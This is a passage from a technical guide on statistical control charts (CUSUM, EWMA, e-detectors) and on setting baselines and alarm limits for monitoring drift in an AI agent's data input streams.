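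One protection is to add outer limits on single readings, so that the chart signals if either the latest reading or the EWMA (or CUSUM) is too far out. Ordinary three-sigma limits would cause too many false alarms. The false-alarm rates of the two charts nearly add up, so a CUSUM with an ARL0 of 465 would see it fall to somewhere above 200. Lucas and Saccucci recommend limits of 4 to 4.5 sigma instead. On normally distributed data, a four-sigma limit gives a false alarm about once in 15,800 readings.

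After a five-sigma jump, a CUSUM chart takes 1.7 readings on average to signal, and a three-sigma chart takes 1.0. On an hourly stream, adding a three-sigma rule to the CUSUM therefore saves less than an hour, which may not justify a second rule, particularly when a hard threshold already catches the worst failures. The second rule is easier to justify for a stream with one reading a day, or for a chart with a very small k or λ.

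Outer limits also make the chart react to isolated spikes. If a source often produces single odd readings, Lucas and Saccucci suggest omitting any single reading beyond four sigma from the average and signalling only if the next reading is also beyond four sigma. For the feed, this would apply to hourly means above 24 minutes. Without this rule, one hourly mean above 28.5 minutes is enough to push the CUSUM from zero past its limit. Lucas and Saccucci advise against using the rule routinely, because frequent outliers are a quality problem in themselves.

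### Changes in spread and in counts

A feed can become more variable while its average stays the same. Suppose the standard deviation of its hourly means rises from 3 minutes to 4.5. Douglas Hawkins's method converts each standardized reading z to v = (√|z| − 0.822)/0.349. When the spread is unchanged, v is roughly normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its mean rises when the spread grows. A CUSUM of v with k = 0.25 and h = 6 has an ARL0 of 251. It detects this 50% increase in about 19 readings, while a Shewhart chart of v with the same ARL0 takes 103.

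The spread chart also helps explain alarms on the mean chart. Greater spread can trigger a CUSUM of the mean even if the mean hasn't moved. In an example from Bourazas, doubling the standard deviation cut the average time to an alarm from 200 readings to about 15. A shift in the mean can also trigger the spread chart, so Hawkins recommended running both. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a case where the spread chart crossed its limit only briefly while the mean chart stayed above its own, which pointed to a shift in the mean.

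For counts, the likelihood ratio gives a different allowance. If events normally arrive at a rate of r₀ per hour and the team wants to detect a rise to r₁, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the chart adds each hour's count minus

k = (r₁ − r₀) / (ln r₁ − ln r₀).

A Poisson CUSUM suits corrupted records, which Shewhart charts monitor poorly. At 400 calls an hour, one corrupted record per 1,000 calls is 0.4 per hour. To detect a doubling to 0.8, the chart subtracts a reference value k of 0.4/ln 2, or 0.58, from each hour's count. An hour with no corrupted records lowers the sum by 0.58, and an hour with two raises it by 1.42.

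Siegmund's formula assumes normal readings, so other readings need a different way to set the limit. Lorden showed that if the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, setting its limit to ln(γ) guarantees an ARL0 of at least γ. For γ = 370, the limit is 5.9, or about 8.5 when the chart counts events. The chart would then take roughly a day and a half to detect a doubled rate. The true ARL0 can be much higher than the guaranteed minimum. For normal readings with k = 0.5, a limit of 5 guarantees an ARL0 of only 148 for one sum, but the true figure is about 930. A team could simulate the chart to find a lower limit with an acceptable ARL0.

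### The Page-Hinkley test

Machine-learning engineers may already have a CUSUM in their software as the Page-Hinkley test, a popular method for detecting concept drift, which is a change over time in the data or relationships that a model has learned. The test keeps a running sum of each reading minus the mean and an allowance, and signals when the sum has risen far enough above its lowest point. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that the test is mathematically equivalent to Page's chart. Measuring from the lowest point has the same effect as restarting the sum at zero.

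Franck and colleagues found that quality engineers usually take the mean from a separate baseline period, while papers on concept drift mostly use the average of all readings so far, including the current one. During a slow ramp, that average rises with the readings and hides part of the change.

They also found little or no discussion in the concept-drift literature of a stream's normal variation (its standard deviation, sigma). Without sigma, a team can't tell how often a given threshold will cause false alarms. The feed has a sigma of 3 minutes, so an allowance of 1.5 minutes and a threshold of 15 minutes give it an average of 465 hours between false alarms (ARL0). If sigma were 6 minutes, the same settings would give a false alarm about every 14 hours.

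## Setting a baseline when the inputs are not stationary

The run lengths in the last two sections assume that the team knows the feed's true mean and sigma, that readings are independent and roughly normal, and that neither the mean nor the spread depends on the time of day. Real inputs break all of these assumptions to some extent, but the team can usually compensate by using a longer baseline or accepting slower detection. Deciding when to update the baseline is harder. A baseline that never changes can eventually cause alarms every day, but updating it automatically from the stream can hide a slow decline for months.

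### Errors in the estimated mean and sigma

*On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports that textbooks advise estimating control limits from 20 to 40 samples of about five units each. For single readings, such as the feed's hourly means, it cites a 1993 recommendation of about 300. With that many readings, the chart behaves as intended on average across the baselines a team might have collected. But a team has only one baseline, and its chart can be much worse than the average.

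Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, simulated CUSUM charts designed to have an ARL0 (the average number of readings before a false alarm) of 100. When the baseline was estimated from 50 readings, more than a fifth of the charts had an ARL0 below 50. Even with 1,000 readings, ARL0 varied substantially from chart to chart.

For a three-sigma chart, most of the damage comes from the error in sigma, and its size follows from the chi-square distribution. This table shows the ARL0 that nine teams in ten would reach or exceed if each used its own baseline and aimed for 370:

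| Baseline readings | Time on the hourly feed | ARL0 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 day | 65 |
| 100 | 4 days | 155 |
| 336 | 2 weeks | 230 |
| 672 | 4 weeks | 265 |
| 7,000 | 10 months | 335 |

The last row helps explain why Goedhart, da Silva and colleagues say that guaranteeing a false-alarm rate requires several hundred or several thousand baseline samples. A team with one feed can settle for fewer, though a single day of data is clearly too little. With two weeks of data, an unlucky team gets a false alarm about every 10 days instead of every 15, which is only a nuisance.

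CUSUM and EWMA charts are also sensitive to errors in the estimated mean, because a wrong centre line affects them like a small lasting shift. Zwetsloot and Woodall (2017), in *A head-to-head comparative study of the conditional performance of control charts*, found that such errors have almost no effect on a Shewhart chart but lower the ARL0 of the other two. If the feed's estimated mean is 0.1 sigma too low, the ARL0 of a three-sigma Shewhart chart falls only from 370 to about 353. By Siegmund's approximation, the ARL0 of a CUSUM with k = 0.5 falls from 469 to about 350, and that of a CUSUM with k = 0.25 and the same intended ARL0 falls to about 285. The small k that helps detect slow ramps therefore needs a longer baseline.

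Teams can allow for these errors by widening the limits. Gandy and Kvaløy choose the new limit with a bootstrap, which treats the baseline readings as the whole population. They draw a new baseline of the same size from those readings, with replacement, re-estimate the mean and sigma, and calculate how far the resulting limit is from the one that would give the intended ARL0. After 1,000 repeats, they can choose a correction large enough for 90% of them. In their simulations, about 90% of corrected charts reached the intended ARL0, compared with about half of uncorrected ones, and detection took only slightly longer. Because the correction varies from run to run, Does and colleagues suggest averaging it over perhaps 100 runs.

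On the feed, allowing for the error in estimating sigma from a two-week baseline delays detection much more with a three-sigma chart than with a CUSUM. The three-sigma chart needs limits at about 3.16 sigma, which raises its average time to detect a one-sigma shift from 44 hours to 65. The CUSUM needs h = 5.5 instead of 5, which adds only about an hour.

### Readings that depend on each other

The first nine readings after the feed slipped averaged 15.4 minutes, which is 3.4 standard deviations above normal if the readings are independent. If readings one hour apart instead have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further hour, the average of nine readings has a standard deviation of 1.6 minutes rather than 1. An average of 15.4 is then only about 2.2 standard deviations above normal, and the chance of an average that high without drift rises from about 1 in 3,400 to about 1 in 60.

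Correlation can also distort the limits. *Design Strategies for Individual and Moving Range Control Charts* (1994) recommends estimating sigma from the differences between successive readings. There is a good reason for this, since a shift in the middle of the baseline inflates the ordinary standard deviation but affects only one of the differences. However, if neighbouring readings have a correlation of φ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of

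σ√(2(1 − φ)).

The usual formula assumes that φ is zero, so it estimates sigma as σ√(1 − φ) whatever the actual φ is. When φ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.71 of the true value, or 2.1 minutes for the feed. The "three-sigma" limits are then 5.6 and 18.4 minutes instead of 3 and 21, which explains the false-alarm rate of about one in 30 mentioned earlier. SAS's *Autocorrelation in Process Data* shows limits that also look too tight for 100 readings from a chemical process.

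Sigma is worth computing both ways. If the estimate from differences is well below the ordinary standard deviation, either the readings are correlated or the mean moved during the baseline. A plot of the readings will often show which.

Using the right sigma fixes the limits for single readings but not for charts that combine readings. An EWMA's variance grows by a factor of

(1 + φ(1 − λ)) / (1 − φ(1 − λ)).

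With φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the factor is 2.33, so the feed's EWMA has a standard deviation of 1.53 minutes instead of 1. About one point in 19 falls outside limits set at L = 2.96, compared with about one in 325 for independent readings. CUSUMs have the same weakness: in Bourazas's example, ARL0 fell from 200 to 38.

Published comparisons disagree on which chart handles correlated data best. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* reports that an EWMA's ability to detect shifts is quite robust to correlation. In *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026) warn that EWMAs on correlated data either give too many false alarms or miss real drift. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (2019) describes a comparison in which the CUSUM, the EWMA and the Shewhart chart each performed best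 under a different pattern of correlation. A team probably gains more from setting control limits from its own past data than from looking for the best type of chart.

One remedy is to widen the limits to match the true variation, which gives 12 ± 4.5 minutes for the feed's EWMA. But after the slip, the EWMA settles around 15 minutes, below the new upper limit of 16.5, so it signals only when random variation carries it above that limit.

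The other common remedy is to chart forecast errors. The harness predicts each reading from the one before it and plots the difference between the reading and the prediction:

eₜ = (xₜ − μ) − φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ).

If the model is right, these errors are independent and the ordinary limits apply. But the forecast soon adapts to a shift, which makes the shift harder to detect. When the feed slips by 3 minutes, the first error is 3 minutes too high on average, but later ones are only 1.5 minutes too high because the forecast already includes half of the slip. The errors have a standard deviation of 2.6 minutes, so a one-sigma shift in the feed becomes a 0.58-sigma shift in the errors. A CUSUM takes about 28 hours to detect it instead of 10.

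Most of that delay is unavoidable because each correlated reading adds only a third as much evidence of a lasting shift as an independent one. When the shift is big, the first forecast error is often enough to trigger an alarm. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found that forecast-error charts were mostly better for shifts larger than two standard deviations.

Drift during the baseline can also distort a forecast model. If the feed was already getting slower, neighbouring readings will look more alike than they should, and the estimate of φ will be too high. With φ = 0.9, a lasting one-sigma shift appears in the forecast errors as only 0.23 sigma. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend fitting the model on the first part of the baseline and setting limits from its errors on the rest. This avoids testing the model on the data used to fit it, but leaves less data for each step.

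### Daily cycles and uneven spread

Suppose the feed normally averages 9 minutes by day and 15 at night, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes around each. Over the whole day the mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 3.6. If a CUSUM uses these whole-day figures, its upper sum rises by about 4 during a normal 12-hour night, close to the limit of 5, and it gives a false alarm roughly one night in three. It also misses a rise in the daytime mean from 9 to 12 minutes, because the daytime readings then average the same as the whole-day mean it uses as its centre line.

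The harness can avoid both problems by comparing each reading with the mean for that hour of the week. In this example, a 3-minute rise becomes 1.5 times the remaining standard deviation, and a CUSUM detects it in about six hours on average. Detection is faster, but the method needs much more baseline data. Four weeks provide only four readings for each of the week's 168 hours, and a mean of four readings is typically off by half a standard deviation. Pooling weekdays together and weekend days together gives 20 readings for each weekday hour and eight for each weekend hour, which is a better use of a short baseline if weekdays are alike.

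The spread can have a cycle too. If the feed has a quarter as many records per hour at night, its hourly means will vary about twice as much then. If the mean is always 12 minutes but sigma is 2 minutes by day and 4 at night, three-sigma limits based on the overall standard deviation are 12 ± 9.5 minutes. These limits would give a false alarm about once every five nights and take about 1,700 daytime readings to detect a 3-minute rise. A three-sigma chart using the correct daytime sigma would need 15.

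Shares have a related problem when there are many calls. With 10,000 calls an hour and a normal truncation rate of 2%, the formula for a share gives limits of 2% ± 0.42 percentage points. These limits cover sampling error but not changes in the underlying rate. If that rate normally varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about one hour in five will be outside the limits. Zwetsloot and colleagues mention Donald Wheeler's alternative, which is to treat the shares as ordinary readings and estimate their variation from past data. This gives wider limits because it includes the hour-to-hour variation, and it works as long as the past variation has only normal causes.

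### Skewed measures

For a stream with a long upper tail, such as response length, Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend taking the limits from percentiles instead of using three sigma. To match the false-alarm rate of a three-sigma chart, each limit should leave 0.135% of readings outside it. A two-week baseline of 336 hourly readings has, on average, less than half a reading beyond each limit, which is too little data to estimate the limits well.

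Wu and Apley (2026), in *Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts*, faced the same difficulty when monitoring predictive models. They note that setting the limit directly from a percentile, with a false-alarm rate of 0.001, requires a separate test sample much larger than 1,000 points. Their bootstrap method sets the limit from the data used to fit the model, so it needs no held-out data.

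A bootstrap can also help a CUSUM with skewed data. Gandy and Kvaløy tested charts on exponentially distributed readings, which are strongly skewed. Corrections that assumed a normal distribution did not achieve the target ARL0, but corrections based on the baseline readings worked well, particularly with 500 readings. For Shewhart charts with small baselines, they prefer to assume a distribution, because a bootstrap can't produce extreme values that aren't in the baseline.

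Averaging more records brings a measure's distribution closer to normal, though Does and colleagues report that very skewed data can require far larger samples than people expect. Transforming the data is risky. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a study in which a widely recommended power transformation of exponential data made it very hard to detect a fall in the mean. On a chart of the number of calls between corrupted records, a fall in the mean indicates that corruption has become more frequent, which is the change the team wants to detect.

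### Charts that learn as they go

A self-starting CUSUM compares each reading with the mean and standard deviation of all earlier readings, so monitoring can begin after a few readings, without a long baseline. This suits a new source, but an early shift may become part of the baseline before the chart detects it.

If a one-sigma shift occurs after n readings, the running mean will have moved by m/(n + m) sigma after m more. With k = 0.5, the upper sum tends to rise only until m equals n. A shift after 20 readings raises the sum by only about 4 on average, short of the usual limit of 5, while a shift after 50 readings raises it by about 10. A self-starting chart is therefore most likely to miss a fault that begins in the chart's first day.

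Updating an ordinary baseline during monitoring has similar risks. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated charts that updated their limits after every sample that didn't signal. They began with 200 good samples of five readings each, and the process sometimes shifted by half a standard deviation. When staff investigated each alarm and correctly removed all the bad data, the Shewhart chart then signalled on 2.8% of bad samples and 0.27% of good ones. When staff relied on the chart alone, it signalled on 1.7% of bad samples and 0.44% of good ones. The CUSUM chart's detection rate fell only from 13% to 12%.

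A more cautious approach is to wait for evidence that the process is healthy before updating the baseline with new data. *CautiousLearning* (Capizzi and Masarotto, 2019) provides software for this. Its rule sums the squared distances of new readings from the baseline mean, measured in sigma, and allows an update when the sum over d readings is below 1.5d − 50. Each squared distance averages 1 when nothing has changed and 1 + δ² after a shift of δ sigma. The rule therefore tends to block updates after shifts larger than about 0.7 sigma, but eventually accepts smaller shifts as normal.

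*Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022) tested the rule on Shewhart charts with 50 baseline readings. After a half-sigma shift, more than 60% of the charts updated on shifted data before they signalled. Updating on shifted data sometimes made detection faster, probably because limits based on only 50 readings are so imprecise that more data helps even when some of it is shifted. A team with two to four weeks of hourly readings probably has much less to gain from the extra data.

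### How a rolling baseline hides a ramp

A rolling baseline goes further than these methods because it also drops old readings. Suppose the harness compares each reading with the average of the previous w readings, and the stream rises steadily by s sigma per reading. On average, the readings in the window are (w + 1)/2 steps old, so the new reading is above their average by

s(w + 1)/2.

This gap stays the same however long the ramp continues. With s = 0.02 and w = 30, it is 0.31 sigma. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 subtracts more than that at every step, so its upper sum tends to fall back to zero. It may still signal by chance, somewhat more often than on an unchanged stream, but an alarm is no more likely in the second month than in the second week.

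This ramp adds 1.4 minutes a day to the feed's mean age. After two weeks the mean is 32 minutes, almost three times its normal value, and every record may still be under the hard limit of 60 minutes. The chart with the rolling baseline measures a gap of less than one minute, whereas a CUSUM with a fixed baseline would signal within about two days on average.

Longer windows only hide slower ramps. The gap stays below k whenever s is less than 2k/(w + 1), which for k = 0.5 gives these limits:

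| Rolling window | Fastest hidden rise per day | Rise per window |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 2.3 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 1 week | 0.43 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 30 days | 0.10 minutes | 3.0 minutes |

In each case, the feed can get worse by almost one sigma per window indefinitely. With a 30-day window, its mean age could rise from 12 minutes to 48 in a year. Recomputing the baseline once per window instead of every hour roughly doubles the average gap, which halves these rates but doesn't solve the problem.

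A rolling baseline can also hide a sudden shift. After a one-sigma step, a baseline with a 30-hour window moves halfway to the new level within 15 hours. By then the CUSUM has risen by only about 4 on average, so whether it passes the limit of 5 depends largely on chance. If it doesn't, it tends to fall back and the chart misses the shift. A one-week window leaves plenty of time to detect the step.

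A centre line that follows an EWMA has the same effect. Louw and colleagues describe a chart that compares each reading with the previous EWMA value, and they list its tolerance of slow, steady changes as an advantage. When the input ramps by s per reading, the gap between the two values settles at s/λ, which is 0.1 sigma for s = 0.02 sigma and λ = 0.2. This tolerance may be useful where slow change is harmless, but it makes the chart unsuitable for detecting sub-threshold drift.

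Differencing, which Microsoft uses in its data validation, is the most extreme case. It replaces each reading with its change from the one before. A lasting step then displaces only one point, and a one-sigma step displaces it by only 0.71 times the standard deviation of the differences. A ramp of 0.02 sigma per hour becomes a constant shift of 0.014 standard deviations, which is practically undetectable. Comparing each reading with the same hour a week earlier, similar to Meta's weekday comparisons, keeps a step visible for a week.

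### Why AWS recommends rolling baselines

AWS recommends updating baselines on a rolling basis, weekly for agents that developers are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones. Its reason is that normal behaviour changes as an agent matures, so a baseline frozen at launch will eventually flag every day as abnormal.

Suppose a supplier changes its refresh schedule and the feed's mean age settles at 14 minutes instead of 12, which everyone accepts. A CUSUM that still used the old mean would signal about once every 21 hours. People would soon ignore it and would probably miss the next real change.

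But the same guide also recommends catching gradual drift that adds up to a significant change, such as a slowly rising escalation rate. An automatic rolling baseline can hide this kind of drift. Such a baseline makes more sense for an agent's behaviour, which its developers often change on purpose, than for the age of a supplier's records. When the records get older, somebody should find out why before the baseline adjusts to the new age.

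*Cautious learning* describes a trade-off between fixed baselines, which need a lot of data to work well, and adaptive baselines, which miss early and small shifts and then incorporate the bad readings. For a team mainly worried about slow decline, a fixed baseline that people can update manually is usually better. A second chart with a rolling baseline can still help detect sudden changes, but its false alarms add to those of the first chart.

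### A fixed reference with reviewed resets

Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest reviewing a chart's baseline regularly, and starting a review early if false alarms become more common. They also say that there are no specific guidelines yet for how often to do this or which data to use. The following procedure is one way to apply their advice to an input stream:

1. Collect at least two full weeks of readings, and preferably four. Remove a reading only if there is a known special cause for it, because removing valid extremes makes sigma too small.

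2. Check that the period was stable. For the feed, if neighbouring hours have a correlation of 0.5, the means of two good weeks will usually differ by less than about 1.1 minutes. A bigger gap suggests that the feed was already drifting.

3. Check that the period was good, since a source can be wrong and stable at the same time. Known-answer queries should have returned the right answers, and record ages should fit the supplier's stated refresh schedule. The incident log shouldn't contain any unresolved problem with the source.

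4. Allow for daily cycles and correlation, set the limits, and run the chart on other past data from when the source was healthy. If it signals much more often than planned, the model of normal behaviour is probably wrong.

5. Save the mean, sigma, dates and limits, and don't let the software change them. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) argues that any claimed guarantee should also name the chart, the method of estimation, the amount of baseline data and the probability that the guarantee holds.

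6. Reset the baseline only after a logged change that someone has reviewed. The reviewer should confirm that the cause explains the size of the shift and that the new level is acceptable to users.

7. Collect a new baseline from after the change, and repeat the checks. Keep the original mean on record.

The size check in step 6 matters because a real change can hide a fault. Suppose the supplier starts refreshing its data every 24 minutes instead of every 20. If records arrive evenly between refreshes, their mean age should rise by about 2 minutes. If it rises by 5, the new schedule explains only about 2 of those minutes, and resetting the baseline to 17 minutes would make the other 3 part of normal behaviour.

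The team needs the original mean because a series of individually harmless resets can add up. If four reviewers each accept a rise of 1.5 minutes, the feed's hourly mean goes from 12 minutes to 18. If answers start to get worse at 18 minutes, the team can make that a fixed ceiling for the hourly mean and raise it only with new evidence about what users need.

The team can update the baseline's daily pattern more freely than its overall level. If the busy period moves from morning to afternoon, the team can re-estimate the hourly means and then shift them all by the same amount so that their average still equals the reference mean. The chart then follows the new daily pattern but can still detect a general rise in record age.

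When a chart keeps signalling and nobody has found a cause, resetting it would stop the alarms but discard the only evidence that something changed. If the new level is clearly harmless, the team can accept it until a set review date and record that the cause is unknown. The rise should still count towards the ceiling.

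## Setting alarm limits across many inputs and answering alarms

A team watching one hourly stream can tolerate a false alarm every 15 days. But an agent that reads from 20 sources, with ten measures on each, has 200 hourly streams and 4,800 chart points a day. Three-sigma limits on all of them would give about 13 false alarms a day, and people who get too many alerts stop reading them, as Meta's engineers did. A team with many streams needs much wider limits, and a chart that can still detect drift with them.

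### False alarms across 200 streams

The expected number of false alarms a day is the number of points divided by ARL0. Both CUSUMs in this table use k = 0.5:

| Chart on every stream | ARL0 (hours) | False alarms across 200 streams | Hours to detect a one-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-sigma | 370 | 13 a day | 44 |
| All four Western Electric rules | 92 | 52 a day | 9 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 10 a day | 10 |
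| CUSUM, h = 10 | 70,700 | One a fortnight | 20 |

Doubling h cuts false alarms by a factor of about 150 and only doubles the delay. Siegmund's approximation shows why. Its main term is e^(2kb), where b is h + 1.166, so ARL0 grows exponentially with h. After a shift of δ sigma, k − δ takes the place of k. That is a negative number when the shift is larger than k, so the exponential term almost vanishes and leaves a straight line:

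ARL1 ≈ b/(δ − k) − 1/(2(δ − k)²).

On an unchanged stream, the sum tends to fall, so it reaches a high limit only after an unusual run of high readings. With k = 0.5, raising h by one unit makes such a run about 2.7 times rarer. After a one-sigma shift, the sum rises by half a sigma per reading on average, so raising h by one unit delays the alarm by only two readings on average.

This pattern holds for every chart, not only the CUSUM. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews the general result that, when ARL0 is large, the shortest achievable delay is about ln(ARL0) divided by the information in each reading, which is δ²/2 for normal readings. If the number of streams doubles and the team wants the same total number of false alarms, a well-tuned chart therefore needs about 1.4 more hours to detect a one-sigma shift and 5.5 more to detect a half-sigma shift.

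Charts of single readings scale badly by comparison. A Shewhart chart would need limits at about 4.3 sigma to match the last row of the table, and would then take around 100 days to detect a one-sigma shift.

The stricter CUSUM is much slower to detect smaller shifts. With k = 0.5, raising h from 5 to 10 increases the delay for a half-sigma shift from 38 hours to 125. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 and h = 18.4 has the same ARL0 and detects that shift in about 70 hours, though it takes five hours longer to detect a one-sigma shift. The CUSUM with k = 0.25 is probably the better choice for a large set of streams that mostly decline slowly.

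Achieving one false alarm a fortnight also depends heavily on an accurate model of normal behaviour. If the team underestimates sigma by 10%, ARL0 falls by a factor of six at h = 10, compared with 2.4 at h = 5. Correlation has a larger effect. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.5 and the limits ignore it, ARL0 at h = 10 is probably only a few hundred hours, and the 200 streams again produce more than ten false alarms a day. Charts of single readings are less affected by correlation. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves that if each point's chance of a false signal is at most α, ARL0 is at least 1/(2α) + 1/2, however the points depend on each other. For α = 0.0027, that is 186 points.

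### Why some false alarms come early

An ARL0 of 370 is an average, so a false alarm can come much sooner. Each point on a three-sigma chart has a 0.27% chance of a false signal regardless of earlier points, so the chance of at least one in the first 100 points is 1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or 24%. Quality Gurus' *Every control chart eventually gives you a signal* gives the median wait as about 257 points. A few very long waits pull the average up to 370. Across 200 streams plotted hourly, about 47 would give a false alarm within their first 100 hours.

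A team can set its limits by the probability of a false alarm within a given period instead of by ARL0. *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior* (2021) does this for variance charts, allowing a 25% chance of a false alarm within 1,000 points. The team with 200 streams might accept a 10% chance of any false alarm in a week. Its streams produce 33,600 points a week in total, so each chart needs an ARL0 of about 320,000. A CUSUM with h = 11.5 achieves that and detects a one-sigma shift in about 23 hours.

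The same calculation helps when more alarms arrive than expected. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes a chart for heart-attack patients with an ARL0 of 180 measurements. Chance alone should trigger it within 60 measurements in 28% of stable patients, but it signalled that early in 39% of the patients who survived. With a stricter limit, the expected figure was 5% and the observed figure was 23%. The paper concludes that potassium levels had changed in some survivors too, though by less than in those who died. If a data team sees a similar excess, either several sources are drifting or the limits were set using a poor model. Replaying healthy data can help tell these apart.

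### False alarms in common drift detectors

Off-the-shelf monitoring software often compares each batch of data with a reference set instead of using a control chart. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, ran five such detectors on data that had not changed. Each simulated day's batch was a random sample from a census dataset with 14 features, so every alarm was false. These are the average numbers of days with an alarm, out of 30:

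| Records per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, cut-off 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Classifier trained to separate new data from old | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

PSI's fixed cut-off produces false alarms on small batches. With ten bins and a large reference set, the PSI of n unchanged records averages about 9/n. For 50 records that is 0.18, just below the cut-off, so ordinary scatter in any feature can push its PSI over the cut-off. With 300 or more records a day, PSI gave no false alarms, but a little-used tool monitored hourly may never produce that many records in an hour.

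The other two detectors, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and least-squares density difference (LSDD), compare all the features at once and rarely gave false alarms. But a detector may give few false alarms because it hardly responds to anything. When Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years over ten days, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test signalled on 90% of the drift days, PSI on 84% and MMD on none.

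Singh also tested the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, and concluded that it cut false alarms substantially but made the detectors less sensitive. The published results support neither claim. For all three detectors that used the correction, false-alarm counts are identical with and without it at every batch size, and Singh reports no detection rates with it. The corrected threshold is also wrong, since 0.05 divided by 14 features is 0.0036, not 0.007. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, but these three detectors averaged between 0.2 and 0.35. That is closer to what a threshold of 0.007 would give, so the uncorrected runs may have used it by mistake. The PSI results don't depend on any of this.

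### Correcting for many tests

On the 200 streams, a Bonferroni correction that allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each hour allows each stream a 0.025% chance. For charts of single readings, this puts the limits at 3.66 sigma. There would still be about 1.2 false alarms a day, because the correction only accounts for the number of streams checked in a single hour. A one-sigma shift would take about 256 hours to detect.

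The Bonferroni correction is meant to prevent any false alarm. A team with limited time may care more about the share of its alarms that are false. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes limiting this share as a way to manage resources. The expected value of the share is called the false discovery rate, and the usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A stream's p-value is the chance that it would look at least this unusual if nothing had changed. The procedure sorts the K streams' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank r at which the p-value is at most qr/K, where q is the permitted false discovery rate, and flags the first r streams. With 200 streams and q = 10%, a lone drifting stream needs a p-value of at most 0.0005, but ten streams that drift together need only 0.005 each.

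Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, compared the methods in a simulation with 20 features, five of which had drifted:

| Method | False discovery rate | Drifted features found |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.2% | 99.8% |
| Bonferroni | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 4.8% | 91.2% |

The simulation suits Benjamini-Hochberg because a quarter of the features had drifted. If only one stream in 200 drifts, the procedure is barely more sensitive than Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg is most useful when a fault in one source affects many measures at once.

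Combining linked streams into one chart also reduces the number of tests, but whether it helps depends on how the fault spreads. In *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, Chen, Yang and Yao (2018) simulated an older multivariate CUSUM on 20 measures with an ARL0 of 500. That chart took about 33 readings to detect a shift with a total size of one sigma, whether the shift was in one measure or spread evenly over all 20. By Siegmund's approximation, 20 separate CUSUMs with the same combined ARL0 would take about 16 readings if one measure shifted, but more than 50 if the shift was spread evenly.

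### E-detectors

The limits so far assume a particular distribution for normal readings. An e-detector gives a guaranteed minimum ARL0 with much weaker assumptions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, define it as a running score M that is never negative and that, while nothing has changed, has an expected value no greater than the expected time at which monitoring stops, for any rule about when to stop. One common version is

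Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1), with M₀ = 0.

The factor Lₙ can be any non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value, given all earlier readings, is at most 1 while nothing has changed.

A betting analogy helps explain this. Every hour a new gambler arrives with one dollar, and all the gamblers bet everything they have that the feed has got worse, at odds that are fair or unfavourable to them if it hasn't. On a healthy feed, their expected total after n hours is at most the n dollars they brought. If the chart signals when the total reaches 1,000 dollars, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 hours, because the expected total at the alarm can't exceed the expected number of dollars brought.

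If a mean age of up to 13 minutes counts as normal for the feed, then x/13 is a valid factor, where x is the hourly mean age. It needs no estimate of sigma and doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it is slow to detect drift. After the nine readings from the feed, the score is only 25, and a guaranteed ARL0 of 465 hours requires a limit of 465. With a limit of 70,700, this simple e-detector would take about three days to detect the slip to 15 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the CUSUM with h = 10. Better factors exist, but the guarantee still requires some loss of speed.

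The readings don't have to be independent, but the expected age in every hour, given the earlier readings, must be at most 13 minutes. A feed that is normally slower at night, or after a bad hour, breaks this condition unless the team raises the 13 minutes or lets it vary with the forecast. The method is most useful when the data don't fit a standard distribution. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this with the scores of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much from season to season to fit one. They assumed only that no game's points difference would exceed 80 and that the average difference was at most −1 before any improvement. With a guaranteed ARL0 of 1,000 games, their e-detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

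E-detectors also help with a problem in controlling the false discovery rate over time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any set of charts with a finite ARL0 will eventually signal even if nothing has changed. If nothing has changed and the team looks at its charts when the first alarm arrives, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate is 100% however long the wait. Controlling the rate separately for each hour doesn't solve this, because the alarms determine when the team looks.

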